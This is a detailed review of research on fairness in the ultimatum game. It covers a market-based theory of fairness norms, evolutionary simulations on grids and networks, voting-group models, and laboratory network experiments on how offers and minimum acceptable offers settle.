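Krakovská and colleagues use the large-market results to explain where ideas of fairness come from. People live in communities with many proposers and many responders, and get used to what a responder earns there. When one proposer then makes an offer to one responder in a laboratory, the responder thinks it fair to receive as much as she would have earned in the community. That would be 36.8% if there are as many proposers as responders, or 31.8% if people have moved between the roles until both roles earn the same.

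Both figures are close to some laboratory averages. Krakovská and colleagues cite mean gifts of 28% and 30.6% in two meta-analyses of the dictator game, and an average minimum acceptable offer of 30.8% in a 2001 experiment by Solnick. Mean ultimatum offers are somewhat higher, at 40% and 42.6% in two meta-analyses. Krakovská and colleagues add that Schuster, who arrived at the golden ratio by a different route, proposed a fair offer of 38.2%.

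The resemblance is weak evidence, partly because a dictator's gift, an offer made under threat of refusal and a minimum acceptable offer measure different things. Averages also hide differences between people. More than a third of dictators give nothing and many others give half, so an average of 28% or 31% doesn't mean that many people think 30% is fair.

The model can also produce nearly any figure for the responder's share. A responder's average earnings are e^(−1/c), where c is the number of proposers per responder. That gives 13.5% with one proposer for every two responders and 60.7% with two proposers for every responder. The two proposed figures depend on assuming that the sides are equal in number or in earnings. Krakovská and colleagues note that, even with equal earnings, the responder's share falls if proposers have to spend time or energy finding an opportunity. With a cost equal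 to 10% of the sum, it drops from 31.8% to about 27%.

A more basic problem is that both figures are average earnings that include the times when a responder gets nothing. In a balanced large market, a responder who gets a deal receives 58.2%, but she averages 36.8% because she often gets no deal. In a two-player game she already has a proposer, and no other responder can take the offer from her. If both players first receive their average market earnings, 36.8% for her and 26.4% for the proposer, 36.8% of the sum is left over. Krakovská and colleagues' rule gives all of this remainder to the proposer. Any share for the responder between 36.8% and 73.6% would leave both players at least as well off as in the market, and splitting the remainder equally would give her 55.2%. In the version where both roles earn 31.8%, splitting the remainder equally gives each player half of the sum.

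People might also learn what is fair from the offers they see rather than from their average earnings. Herz and Taubinsky traced at least half of the effect of market experience to the offers people had seen. If this holds generally, people in a balanced community should learn that a fair share is 58.2% or 53.4%, both more than proposers usually offer.

The theory also assumes selfish players, so it predicts the market shares people would get if nobody cared about fairness. The prices in Melbourne suggest that some people in real markets do care. With two sellers and three buyers, someone who learned what is fair from those prices would have expected a share of 35% to 41%, rather than the 27% the theory predicts.

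### An experiment that would test the proposal

A direct test would randomly assign people to markets with different numbers of proposers and responders, let them play many rounds, and then have all of them play a two-player ultimatum game with new partners, in which responders state the lowest offer they would accept. If market experience sets the standard for an acceptable offer, responders from different markets should state different minimums, and the size of the differences would show what they had learned from.

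| Market played first | If responders expect their average market earnings | If they expect the offers they saw | If they expect an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 proposers, 3 responders | 15.9% | 27.3% | 50% |
| 2 proposers, 2 responders | 37.5% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 3 proposers, 2 responders | 60.6% | 72.7% | 50% |

These figures assume that people play the equilibrium. They probably won't, so the experimenters should compare responders' answers with the actual offers and earnings. They would also need to ask what share people consider fair, because someone might accept 20% while thinking it unfair.

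Nobody seems to have run this experiment. Herz and Taubinsky came closest, but their markets had competition on only one side. Responders who had several offers to choose from could not pick the same one as another responder, so average earnings did not differ from visible offers in the way the proposal requires.

Anbarci and Feltovich's participants did play a two-sided market and then name a fair price, most often $10, an even split. In the market with two buyers, buyers who thought their fair share was the 37.5% they earn on average in theory would have named $12.50. This counts somewhat against the proposal, although the question was about a fair price in the market, not between two people who have already met.

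Twenty rounds in a laboratory may be too few to change standards people have formed over many years, so a negative result would not be conclusive. Researchers could instead compare communities with different ratios of employers to job seekers. The formula implies that responders should expect 28.7% where there are 80 proposers for every 100 responders and 43.5% where there are 120. This 15-point difference should be visible in minimum acceptable offers, but the communities would probably also differ in wealth and in how people treat strangers.

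## Simulated populations: fairness spreading by imitation in groups and networks

Krakovská and colleagues tested their market formula on simulated proposers who copied whoever earned the most, but their simulated responders never refused an offer. In many other simulations, every player can refuse. Each player has two numbers, an offer p and a minimum acceptable offer q, and plays the ordinary two-player game with others, usually once in each role. Players then tend to copy the numbers of someone who earned more, often with a small random error. The players don't reason about the game or mind an unequal split. The simulations test whether fair offers and costly refusals can spread anyway, just because players who use them earn well.

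### Why random mixing drives offers towards zero

Page and Nowak (2001), in *A Generalized Adaptive Dynamics Framework can Describe the Evolutionary Ultimatum Game*, simulated 100 players who each played all the others. Each player had an offer, p, and a minimum acceptable offer, q, both random at the start. Players left offspring in proportion to their earnings, and the offspring inherited p and q with an error of at most half a percentage point. The average offer and average minimum both fell almost to zero.

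Suppose everybody offers 40% and accepts 30% or more. A newcomer who offers 35% is never refused and keeps 65% while the others keep 60%, so lower offers spread until they are only just above the minimums. Copying errors then push a few offers slightly below a few of the minimums. A player with a minimum of 30% rejects an offer of 29.5%, while a player with a minimum of 29% accepts it. A high minimum has no benefit to offset this loss, because proposers make the same offer to everybody and cannot raise it for a player who demands more. Minimums therefore fall, and offers then fall too.

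Page and Nowak put this into equations. Where offers and minimums overlap, the average offer rises at the rate 1−p and the average minimum falls at the rate q. Once all offers are above all minimums, the average offer falls at a constant rate and the average minimum stays the same.

Offers stop slightly above zero, at about 1/N, where N is the number of players, because copying depends on relative earnings. A responder who refuses an offer of s loses s but also lowers the average earnings of the other N−1 players by (1−s)/(N−1). Her relative earnings rise if s is below 1/N. This threshold is 1% of the sum in a population of 100 but 20% in a group of five, so this kind of spite can benefit a player who competes with only a few others.

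When each player had to offer exactly the minimum they would accept, so that p equals q, the same 100 simulated players converged instead on offers of about half. Researchers call such players empathetic. If a player with p = q = 30% meets one with p = q = 40%, only the 40% offer is accepted, so the player who made it keeps 60% and the other gets 40%. The player with the higher number earns more when both are below one half, and the player with the lower number earns more when both are above it.

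The fair outcome depends heavily on this restriction, which evolution does not produce under random mixing. A player who offers half but accepts anything never earns less than one who offers half and insists on half. Zhang, Liu and Li (2019), in *Effects of empathy on the evolution of fairness in group-structured populations*, report that Page and Nowak later found that a small fraction of empathetic players is enough to make offers fairer, but that natural selection does not preserve that fraction under random mixing.

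### A cluster of fair players on a grid

In *The spatial ultimatum game*, Page, Nowak and Sigmund (2000) placed players on a ring or a grid, where they played with their neighbours and competed with them for places in the next generation. Offers settled at around 34% instead of collapsing, according to Iranzo, Román and Sánchez (2011) in *The spatial Ultimatum game revisited*.

For example, suppose stingy players offer 10% and accept anything, while fair players offer 30% and refuse anything less. Each pair of neighbours plays twice, swapping roles. Two stingy players earn 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 each, and two fair players earn 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 each. When a fair player meets a stingy one, only the fair player's offer is accepted, so the fair player earns 0.7 and the stingy one 0.3.

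Under random mixing, a rare fair player earns 0.7 per meeting. The stingy majority mostly meet each other and earn nearly 1, so the fair strategy dies out. On a grid, the stingy players who lose money to refusals are the fair players' neighbours and competitors. If nine fair players form a 3×3 block in a stingy population where everybody has four neighbours, the earnings are as follows.

| Player | Fair neighbours | Stingy neighbours | Earnings |
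|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, centre of the block | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Fair, middle of a side | 3 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Fair, corner | 2 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Stingy, touching the block | 1 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Stingy, elsewhere | 0 | 4 | 4.0 |

Suppose each position's next occupant copies either the old occupant or one of the four neighbours, with probabilities proportional to their earnings. A stingy player next to the middle of a side turns fair with probability 3.7/17.6, or 21%, and the fair player beside it turns stingy with probability 3.3/17.8, or 19%. A fair player at a corner has two stingy neighbours, so it turns stingy more often, 38% of the time. Overall, the number of fair players rises from 9 to 9.09 on average.

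If the fair players offer 40% instead, the block of nine shrinks to 8.87 on average. The break-even offer is about 34%, the same as the simulated average, though the match is partly coincidence because clusters in a simulation have many shapes and sizes. A lone fair player offering 30% leaves only 0.8 successors on average, so fair players need some luck to form a first small patch. A long straight border of fair players moves forward at any fair offer below half.

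The patch survives only because its fair players refuse the 10% offers. If they accepted, a stingy neighbour would earn 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 from each meeting with one of them, more than anybody else, and stinginess would spread into the patch. A fair player who refuses loses 0.1 but makes the neighbour lose 0.9, which is the same kind of spite that is advantageous in a group of five.

### Neighbours, shared neighbours and hubs

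If refusing is worthwhile because players compete locally, fairness should weaken as neighbourhoods grow. *The effect of the topology on the spatial ultimatum game* (Kuperman and Risau Gusman, 2007) tested this with 1,000 to 10,000 players. It compared a ring, where players are linked to the nearest few on each side, with a random network in which everybody has the same number of links. Even in the random network, offers stayed well above zero when players had few neighbours, but they fell much closer to zero when the number of neighbours rose slightly. On the ring, offers fell much less.

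In the ring, unlike in the random network, a player's neighbours are often neighbours of each other. The clustering coefficient is the share of neighbour pairs that are linked in this way. When Kuperman and Risau Gusman gradually rewired the ring, keeping each player's number of links the same, average offers fell almost in proportion to the clustering coefficient.

The reason can be worked out from the payoffs in their appendix. If two linked fair players have four neighbours each in a stingy population, they share two of those neighbours on the ring. Each shared neighbour loses money when both fair players refuse its offers, and it can copy either of them, so the pair grows on average if it offers less than about 29%. In a random network they share no neighbours, and the pair grows only if it offers less than about 15%. The fair players earn the same in both cases, but on the ring their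 refusals are concentrated on fewer competitors.

Kuperman and Risau Gusman propose that differences in social networks could explain why offers vary so much between societies. Their model produces a wide range of offers, but they did not measure the network of any real society, so the proposal remains untested.

Real social networks also have hubs, people with far more links than most. *The Ultimatum Game in complex networks* (Sinatra, Iranzo and colleagues, 2009) compared networks with and without hubs, each with 10,000 players and an average of four links per player. Each player compared earnings with one random neighbour and, if the neighbour had earned more, copied it with a probability proportional to the difference. When a player's offer (p) had to equal the smallest offer they would accept (q), offers in the network without hubs clustered around half. With hubs, offers spread more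 widely and some stayed above half, because a hub can earn a little from each of many games. A hub with 40 links among players who average four could offer nearly 90% and still earn about as much as its neighbours.

Once the neighbours copy a hub, they earn more with it and the strategies stop changing. Few strategies survive in any one run, and which ones survive depends largely on the hubs' starting strategies. The wide spread of offers in Sinatra and colleagues' results therefore comes mostly from differences between runs. When p and q could vary separately, offers were most often around 30% in both kinds of network, and most players had a minimum no higher than their own offer.

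### How much depends on the copying rule

Iranzo and colleagues varied the rules on a 40-by-40 grid. In some runs players always copied their best-earning neighbour, and in others they picked a random neighbour and copied them only sometimes. Roles could be fixed or random, and copying could be exact or include errors of up to 0.1 percentage points. When each player's offer (p) had to equal the smallest offer they would accept (q), every version but one ended with everybody offering about half. In the exception, which had no randomness, patches of players with different offers stopped changing, and none could spread into another.

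Surprisingly, such small errors can remove this deadlock. Without errors, two neighbours with identical numbers accept each other's offers and earn 1 each. With errors, one has a slightly higher number and refuses the other's offer, so they complete one deal instead of two and earn about 0.5 each on average. A patch of similar players therefore loses half its income. A lone player at 40% surrounded by players with p = q = 30% then earns 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, more than the 2.0 that the others earn among themselves, and its neighbours start copying it. The rise to equal splits thus depends on players who reject 29.95% because they want 30%, and few people would be so exact.

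Iranzo and colleagues also let p and q evolve separately and found that offers often ended up very close to minimums. A later study, *Empathy Emerges Spontaneously in the Ultimatum Game* (2012), found that p = q arises by itself under two conditions. Players must meet only part of the population, and roles must change at random from round to round. Requiring p = q is thus less artificial on a network than under random mixing, where evolution would not produce it.

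For fairness to spread, players also need a wide choice of offers. In *Accuracy in strategy imitations promotes the evolution of fairness*, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2012) divided the range from 0 to 100% into equal intervals and let players on a grid copy only the interval, so their exact numbers varied within it. With three or five intervals, the two stingiest of the viable strategies coexisted. With more intervals, one strategy took over the grid, and finer intervals made that strategy fairer. The table gives the midpoints of the intervals that won most often.

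| Intervals | Winning offer | Winning minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 32% | 23% |
| 21 | 40% | 36% |
| 41 | 45% | 43% |
| 81 | 46% | 45% |
| 161 | 48% | 47% |

Many laboratory experiments let people choose only in steps of 10%, which corresponds to the first row. Szolnoki and colleagues hoped someone would test the effect in the laboratory. In a related paper, *Defense mechanisms of empathetic players in the spatial ultimatum game* (2012), the same three researchers restricted players to a few strategies with p = q and added an invading strategy. Some of these populations cycled instead of settling, with each strategy beating one rival and losing to another.

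Replacing imitation with a different rule changes which strategies prevail as well as the level of offers. Sinatra and colleagues tested a "social penalty", under which the poorest player in the network and all its neighbours are replaced by newcomers with random values of p and q. A player who exploits its neighbours therefore risks being removed along with one of them. When p = q, hubs offered less than 20% and players with few links offered around 75%. When players wanted the same amount in both roles, so that p = 1 − q, the pattern reversed and hubs gave away nearly everything. When p and q could vary independently, most players ended up close to p = 1 − q, whereas under imitation they had ended up close to p = q.

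Zhang and colleagues split 50 players into nine groups and varied how often a newborn player got a random offer and minimum instead of its parent's. When this happened 10% of the time, a larger share of empathetic players moved both offers and minimums towards half. At 40%, a larger share of them lowered offers and raised minimums.

The researchers also found that random change made offers fairer when earnings had little influence on who reproduced. But random offers between 0 and 100% average 50%, so a population without selection also offers half on average. An average near half can therefore mean either that fair players did well or that the simulation was noisy, and telling which requires the distribution of offers.

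### Groups that vote on an offer

In the online voting experiment, people offered more to groups that had to accept unanimously. Santos and colleagues built a simulation to see whether imitation would give the same result. Groups of ten formed at random from a population of 100, one member made an offer to the other nine, and at least M of them had to accept. Players had one of three strategies. Fair players offered 60% and refused 10%, stingy players offered 10% and accepted it, and generous players offered 60% but accepted 10%. Even an offer of 60% is far from equal, since the proposer keeps 40% and each responder gets less than 7%.

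Almost all players were stingy when M was small, but fair and generous players became much more common when at least eight or all nine responders had to accept. The proposers' incentives explain most of this. A stingy proposer keeps 90% if the offer passes, while other proposers keep 40% for certain, so stinginess earns more on average if low offers pass more than 44% of the time. If each responder refuses low offers with the same probability, stinginess loses this advantage once that probability exceeds the following values.

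| Acceptances needed | Refusers needed to make stinginess unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 94% |
| 5 of 9 | 52% |
| 8 of 9 | 20% |
| 9 of 9 | 9% |

Under unanimity, a few fair players who appear by chance are enough to make low offers too risky. A responder who refuses loses at most about 1% of the sum, her share of the low offer, so refusers are hardly at a disadvantage before others change.

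Santos and colleagues then added artificial agents programmed to play the fair strategy permanently. When five of nine acceptances were needed, ten such agents in a population of 100 raised the share of fair players to more than 80% in the long run. The researchers attribute this to the agents giving others more fair players to copy and blocking low offers. The first reason probably accounts for most of the effect. Stingy players can outearn fair ones by only about 0.05 per game, and with the researchers' settings that makes a player about 51% likely to copy a slightly richer one and 49% likely to copy a slightly poorer one. Other players can copy the fixed agents, but the agents never copy anybody. This difference would outweigh the earnings disadvantage even if no low offer were ever blocked. The calculation does not settle whether making a tenth of the population permanently fair would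 have the same effect on people who respond more strongly to earnings.

### Networks of voting groups

In a common network design, each player has a group made up of itself and all its neighbours, so a player with four links takes part in five groups. Two linked players meet in both of their own groups and in the group of every neighbour they share. Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2017), in *Structural power and the evolution of collective fairness in social networks*, found that offers were fairer on networks where players met in many of the same groups and so had more influence over one another. This agrees with the two-player result for shared neighbours, where refusals also worked better when they fell on the same few competitors. Strict acceptance rules again led to fairer offers.

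Hubs take part in many groups, and making them the proposers gives them a further advantage. In networks of 1,000 players, *Evolution of collective fairness in complex networks through degree-based role assignment* varied how a player's number of links affected their chance of proposing. At one extreme, a player with two links was about 55 times as likely to propose as one with four, and at the other the odds were reversed. Offers were highest when players with few links proposed. They were much lower when proposers were chosen at random, and usually stayed low when hubs proposed.

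The outcome depends on whose strategy others copy. Hubs earn the most because they play in the most groups. If hubs propose, the other players can earn something only by accepting what the hubs offer. If players with few links propose, the hubs' income depends on the offers they receive. A hub with generous neighbours then earns more and other hubs copy it, so the generous strategy spreads through it.

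When hubs were the proposers and only a tenth of responders had to accept, the best-connected players earned about five times as much per game as the least connected. When nine tenths had to accept, they earned about three times as much. However, in networks with more links where few responders had to accept, random roles gave the lowest offers of all, so the ranking between random roles and hub proposers does not always hold.

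### Favourites and partner switching

All these groups shared the offer equally. *Evolution of favoritism and group fairness in a co-evolving three-person ultimatum game* (Takesue, Ozawa and Morikawa, 2016) models a game in which one proposer can offer different amounts to two responders, and the deal goes through if either accepts. Each player has a type, represented by a position on a circle, and makes one offer to the responder with the more similar type and another to the other responder. Players copy types along with strategies. Each player starts with 20 links, and from time to time one of them cuts its links to the two partners from its worst game and links to two strangers.

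When players rarely switched partners, proposers favoured the similar responder and left the other with little, much as proposers in Tilburg gave the responder enough to accept and neglected the passive player. With more switching, the neglected responder could leave, and the two offers became equal, though at first both were low. The total offer rose steeply only when switching was frequent, approaching about two thirds, where all three players get the same. It stopped there because a proposer who gave away more would often earn least in the games where it proposed, and so would have less to lose from partners leaving.

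When both responders had to accept, favouritism disappeared even without switching, because no proposer could ignore one of them. Large offers still required frequent switching. Offers rose mainly because of the threat to leave. Proposers who offered more had more links, but when switching was frequent, the minimum offer a responder would accept was almost unrelated to the responder's number of links.

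### Choosing who speaks for the responders

Santos and Bloembergen, in *Fairness in Multiplayer Ultimatum Games Through Moderate Responder Selection*, had N proposers face M responders, drawn from separate populations of 100 each. The group's offer was the average of the proposers' individual offers, and it passed if it at least matched the average of the responders' minimums. Each proposer kept whatever he had not personally offered. With ten proposers, one who cut his offer by ten points lowered the group's offer by only one, so he could free-ride on the others. The three proposers in the London experiment by El Zein and colleagues could not do this, because all of them kept the same amount.

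With responders drawn at random, offers fell to almost nothing. Santos and Bloembergen then ranked the responders by their minimums and selected ten with adjacent ranks. Selecting the least demanding kept offers very low, and selecting the most demanding caused frequent refusals, which left both sides with little. Responders earned the most when the ten ranked around the median represented the group. Compared with selecting the least demanding, this gave responders about 32 times as much and proposers slightly more than half as much.

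A plausible reason for this result is that only selected responders earned anything. Under random selection, a lower minimum is never a disadvantage, but when the middle of the ranking is selected, a responder with an unusually low minimum misses out and so gains nothing by undercutting the others. However, moving the selection up by just five places often produced cycles of fair and unfair offers. Larger groups of proposers also offered less, as the free-rider problem would suggest.

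### Whether people copy high earners

All of these results assume that players can see each other's earnings and strategies. In a real ultimatum game, an onlooker might see an offer and the response to it, but not the lowest offer the responder would accept. Players therefore could not copy a neighbour's p and q exactly.

Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, report behavioural experiments suggesting that imitation accounts for about 62% of strategic choices. They also report recent experiments in which people often responded to what others did rather than to what those others earned. The first result gives the simulations some support, but the second weakens that support, because copying common offers and copying profitable ones can lead a population to different offers. A population that copies whatever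 is common may keep any offer it starts with.

Zheng and colleagues review an alternative to imitation in which players learn from their own results, so they don't need to know what their neighbours earn. In Q-learning, a widely used form, a player keeps a score for each action in each situation. After acting, the player replaces the old score with a weighted average of the old score and the sum of the latest reward and the discounted score of the best action available next. Players mostly choose the action with the highest score and occasionally try another.

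In the cooperation games that the review covers, network structure also mattered under this rule, but only when players interacted with and learned from overlapping sets of neighbours. Cooperation was highest when players gave weight to past experience and to future rewards. Refusal has a different role in the ultimatum game, so these results are only a rough guide to how learning would change offers.

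The results for voting groups depend less on imitation. Santos and colleagues cite their own 2016 simulation, in which players learned by Roth and Erev's rule of repeating choices that had been profitable, and stricter acceptance rules again raised offers. People in the online experiment also offered more under stricter rules, without copying anybody. A strict rule makes a low offer risky for any proposer who notices refusals.

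The case for fair clusters on a grid is weaker because it assumes that players replace their poorer neighbours. Refusing 10% helps a player there only by holding back a competitor. If players judged their choices by their own income alone, refusing 10% in a one-shot game would only cost them that money, and fair clusters would lose the advantage that let them survive.

Even the outcome of random mixing, the baseline, depends on the copying rule. In Page and Nowak's simulations, random mixing leads to offers and minimums near zero. Szolnoki and colleagues use a different copying rule and report that only players who offer less than half and demand more than half remain. These players reject all of each other's offers and earn nothing, so the population drifts at random among strategies that never make a deal. When researchers say that network structure "produces" fairness, they are comparing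 a network's results with one of these baselines, so the size of the effect depends on the baseline as well as the network.

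## Laboratory networks: offers that settle into local communities

Simulated players formed patches of similar offers by copying neighbours who earned more. Han, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of communities and diversity in social networks*, found similar patches in a laboratory experiment, even though the proposers never saw each other's offers and so could not copy them.

The experiment had four sessions of 50 people, half proposers and half responders, who kept the same role for the whole session. Each session lasted 60 to 70 rounds, and participants did not know how many. In each round, a proposer chose one offer out of 100 points, which went to every responder linked to him. A responder chose one minimum acceptable offer, which applied to every proposer linked to her. Each link was a separate game over its own 100 points, so responders did not compete for offers. Players earned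 the average of what they made on their links, so having more links did not earn them more.

Two sessions used networks whose links stayed the same throughout. One network was regular, with four links for each player, and the other was random, with two to six links per player and an average of four. Each had a control session in which players had the same numbers of links but the computer drew new partners every round. Players saw their partners' last choices listed from highest to lowest, so they could not tell who had chosen what, and nobody could build a reputation.

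| Session | Average offer | Spread of offers | Average minimum acceptable offer | Spread of minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular network | 44.9 | 5.9 | 36.4 | 12.7 |
| Its control, new partners every round | 40.3 | 1.6 | 31.7 | 7.6 |
| Random network | 38.9 | 8.3 | 32.8 | 9.9 |
| Its control, new partners every round | 40.7 | 2.3 | 31.5 | 7.9 |

Han and colleagues calculated the spreads by averaging each person's choices over 60 rounds and taking the standard deviation of these averages across people. The networks had no consistent effect on the average offer, which was higher than the control's in one case and lower in the other. But proposers differed from each other about four times as much on a fixed network as in the control. If their averages followed a bell curve, two thirds of the proposers on the random network offered between 31 and 47, and two thirds of those in its control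 offered between 38 and 43. Averaging over rounds exaggerates the contrast a little, because proposers who keep changing partners all meet much the same mix of responders in the long run. But offers also varied more on the networks within single rounds.

By the last round, each network contained four communities of proposers. Proposers in the same community shared many responders and made similar offers, while the community next to them offered noticeably more or less. On the regular network, the boundaries were clear after about 30 rounds and hardly moved afterwards. In the control sessions, all proposers drifted towards similar offers. Responders formed no communities in any session, and those close together on the network often had very different minimums.

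### How one stubborn responder moves her neighbours

Han and colleagues' explanation is that responders differ in the minimum offer they accept, and that proposers adapt to the responders they have. More than half of the proposers ended up choosing the best response to the previous round, meaning the offer that would have earned them the most given the minimums they had just seen. Only a few offers can be best responses, because a proposer gains nothing by offering more than a responder's minimum, so the best offer always equals the minimum of one of the proposer's responders.

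If a proposer has four responders who all accept 30, he offers 30 and earns 70 on each link. If one of them then raises her minimum to 45, he can offer everyone 45 and earn 55 per link, or stay at 30 and earn 70 on three links and nothing on the fourth, an average of 52.5. He therefore raises his offer to 45, and the other three responders also get 45, although they would have accepted 30. If she demands 50 instead, meeting her demand would earn him only 50 per link, so he keeps offering 30 and earns nothing from her.

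More generally, suppose a proposer has k responders, all but one of whom accept q. The last one can push his offer up to

q + (100 − q)/k.

With q = 30 this is 47.5 for a proposer with four responders, 65 for one with two and about 42 for one with six. A proposer with fewer links loses a larger share of his earnings when he loses one. Two demanding responders out of four can push a proposer's offer up to 65, since he would average only 35 per link if he lost both. Offers near or above half therefore need either several demanding responders close together or proposers with few links.

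Proposers who share a demanding responder have the same reason to raise their offers, so similar offers appear side by side. Han and colleagues describe one such case on the regular network. In round 16 a responder had a fairly low minimum and accepted offers from all four proposers linked to her. By round 29 she had raised her minimum and was refusing all four. The proposers raised their offers step by step. Three had a deal with her in round 32, and in round 33 all four did, with offers equal to her minimum or slightly above it.

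The same stubbornness earns a responder little when partners change every round. Suppose that 24 of the 25 responders accept 30, one demands 45, and every proposer makes the offer that would have earned the most in the previous round. The four proposers who have just met the demanding responder raise their offers to 45, but then they mostly meet other responders. Only 16% of the offers she receives are high enough, so she earns about 7 points per link. She would earn 30 by accepting what the others accept, and she earns 45 by holding out on the fixed network.

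### How strong the evidence is

Each condition had only one session. The 25 proposers in a session influenced each other through the responders they shared, so they are not 25 independent observations. Both networks produced a wider spread than both controls, which would happen one time in six if networks made no difference. But that calculation ignores the size of the differences, which would be surprising between sessions with the same rules.

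Responders' minimums also varied more on the networks than in the controls, though Han and colleagues regard this difference as small. If the network sessions happened to have more varied responders, that alone would have made offers there more varied. To check this, the researchers swapped each responder's full sequence of choices between network and control sessions and calculated the best-response offers. These still varied more on the networks, so differences among responders do not account for the result.

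They also simulated networks with hubs, which are too large to fill with laboratory participants. The simulated responders repeated real responders' choices, and the simulated proposers gave best responses. With 1,000 players and an average of four links each, the spread of offers was 5.8 on a fixed network and 2.2 with changing partners, while the average offer was 41 in both. With eight links each, the spread fell to 3.9 and 1.2. That fits the arithmetic above, since a single responder has less influence over a proposer linked to many others.

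The swapping test and the simulations both assume that proposers give best responses, so neither is evidence that they do. Their responders also repeat recorded choices and cannot react to new offers. The exercises show that best responses and fixed links are enough to produce the pattern, but this almost follows logically once responders differ and stay where they are. The findings about what people did are more informative. Proposers followed the minimums around them, and responders mostly did not lower their minimums to fit the offers they got.

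In a game that lasts 60 rounds with the same partners, refusing money can increase a responder's total earnings, though Han and colleagues call responders irrational for doing it. A responder who raises her minimum from 30 to 45 gives up 30 points in each round until the proposers raise their offers, and then gains an extra 15 points in each round. If they take four rounds, she recovers her loss after eight more. A selfish person who understood this could behave exactly like the responder in the example.

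The controls suggest that such bargaining explains only a small part of what responders demanded. Responders in the controls did not benefit from holding out, yet their average minimum was between 31 and 32, close to the 33 on the random network and only about five points below the average on the regular network. Most responders seem to have formed their standards before the experiment.

### Demanding responders in central positions

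*Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that gives better evidence on this point because the same people played under both conditions. The 384 students played in eight groups of 48, again with fixed roles. In most groups, partners changed every round for the first 30 rounds. The researchers then ranked the 24 responders by the minimum offer they would accept and labelled the top six "leaders". Everybody played another 30 rounds on a fixed network.

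The leaders kept their high minimums in both halves. This habit earned them less than the other responders when partners changed, but more on the fixed network. They were therefore not purely strategic, since they held out even when it cost them money.

The groups differed in the leaders' positions in the network. In one version, everybody had four links and the leaders had random positions. In the other two, six central responders had seven links each, the other 18 responders had three, and every proposer still had four. The leaders took the central positions in one of these versions and six neighbouring positions on the edge in the other.

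A simple model shows why this could matter. In the first half, leaders demanded about 40 on average and ordinary responders about 20. A proposer who offers 40 makes a deal on every link and earns 60 on each. One who offers 20 earns 80 on each link to an ordinary responder and nothing on his links to leaders. The better offer depends on the share of his links that lead to leaders.

| Position of the six leaders | Share of proposers' links that lead to leaders | Average earnings from offering 20 | Average earnings from offering 40 |
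|---|---|---|---|
| Regular network | 25% | 60 | 60 |
| On the edge | 19% | 65 | 60 |
| In the centre | 44% | 45 | 60 |

The model thus predicts high offers when leaders are central, low offers when they are on the edge, and a tie between the two on the regular network. Offers were highest with central leaders, averaging 47.9 over the last ten rounds, but they were lowest on the regular network rather than with leaders on the edge. The predicted tie depends on the rounded figures of 20 and 40. If ordinary responders demanded 25, a proposer would do better to offer 40 even on the regular network.

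The model probably mispredicts the edge because it averages over the whole network. The six leaders there sat next to each other, so some proposers must have had several of them among their four responders, while others had none. A proposer with two leaders earns 40 on average by offering 20, so he has reason to raise his offer. With only two groups in each version, chance could also have reversed the order.

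Ordinary responders changed too, and those who shared a proposer with a leader demanded more than the rest. Once a proposer offers 45 to satisfy a leader, a responder who used to accept 20 can demand 40 without losing anything. Her new minimum then makes it more expensive for the proposer to return to a low offer, even though only the leader paid for the original increase.

Two more groups played their first 30 rounds on the regular network and the next 30 with leaders in the centre. The average offer rose from 46.7 to 49.5 and the average minimum from 33.5 to 40.5. The standard deviation of offers fell from 8.1 to 2.3, so proposers' offers became much more alike when the most demanding responders could reach most of the network. Some of this change may be due to experience, because the central arrangement always came second.

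### When everybody plays both roles

Han, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Equal status in Ultimatum Games promotes rational sharing*, had 321 students at Beijing Normal University play both roles, as players do in most simulations. In each round, every student chose one offer and one minimum acceptable offer, which applied to all four partners. Nine groups of 10 to 53 people played on a ring network with fixed partners. Two other groups, of 50 and 58 people, got new partners every round.

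People made much lower offers than in the experiment with fixed roles, and they accepted much less as responders. The table compares roughly the second half of both experiments.

| | Fixed partners, one role | Fixed partners, both roles | New partners, one role | New partners, both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | 43.3 | 19.2 | 41.8 | 13.0 |
| Average minimum acceptable offer | 35.8 | 9.9 | 33.7 | 4.9 |
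| Minimums of 0 or 1 | 4% | 38% | 2% | 55% |
| Offers that were exact best responses | 55% | 40% | 46% | 30% |

In the first round with both roles, offers averaged about 50, but roughly half of the minimums were already 0 or 1. Offers then fell steeply as people discovered how little their partners would accept. Refusals became rare, and players earned on average more than 90 of the 100 points available to each.

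Offers were higher with fixed partners than with new ones (22.8 compared with 17.8 over all 70 rounds), and so were minimums (10.5 compared with 5.7). Han and colleagues suggest that fixed partners make it safe to raise a minimum. A player whose four partners have all been offering at least 15 can demand 15 at little risk, which keeps those offers from falling further. A player about to meet four strangers does not know what they will offer. Consistent with this explanation, the share of minimums at 0 or 1 fell over time with fixed partners and stayed about the same with new ones.

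Group size made little difference, as offers averaged 21 in groups of 10 and 22 in groups of about 50. Offers averaged 26 in the two groups of 30, which had 30 seconds per decision instead of 45. The researchers attribute the higher offers to people having less time to work out the best offer. The comparison between fixed and changing partners rests on only two sessions with changing partners, and the significance tests treat every participant as independent.

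In 76% of the decisions on the ring, people offered more than their own minimum. Han and colleagues classify this as altruistic, but a selfish proposer would often do it too. When the highest minimum among his four partners is 25 or less, his best offer is to match it, because a lower offer would lose at least one of the four deals and would not earn him more overall. If his partners have different minimums, the highest is likely to be above his own, so matching it means offering more than his own minimum. Only 15% of decisions had an offer equal to the player's own minimum, although imitation models predict that this becomes common on networks.

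#### Why responders gave in so easily

Han and colleagues argue that equal status makes people behave more rationally. A person who is always a responder can increase her income only by demanding more. A person with both roles can also keep more of her own 100 points, and probably pays more attention to her offer because it feels like an active choice. They also suggest that unequal roles may provoke the resentment that leads to refusals.

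Dislike of inequality can explain much of the result without any special effect of status. Suppose two partners both offer 10 and accept each other's offers. Each keeps 90 and receives 10, so both earn 100. If one of them refuses the other's offer, she earns 90 and her partner earns 10. She has given up 10 points to put herself 80 ahead, which nobody in the Fehr-Schmidt model would do.

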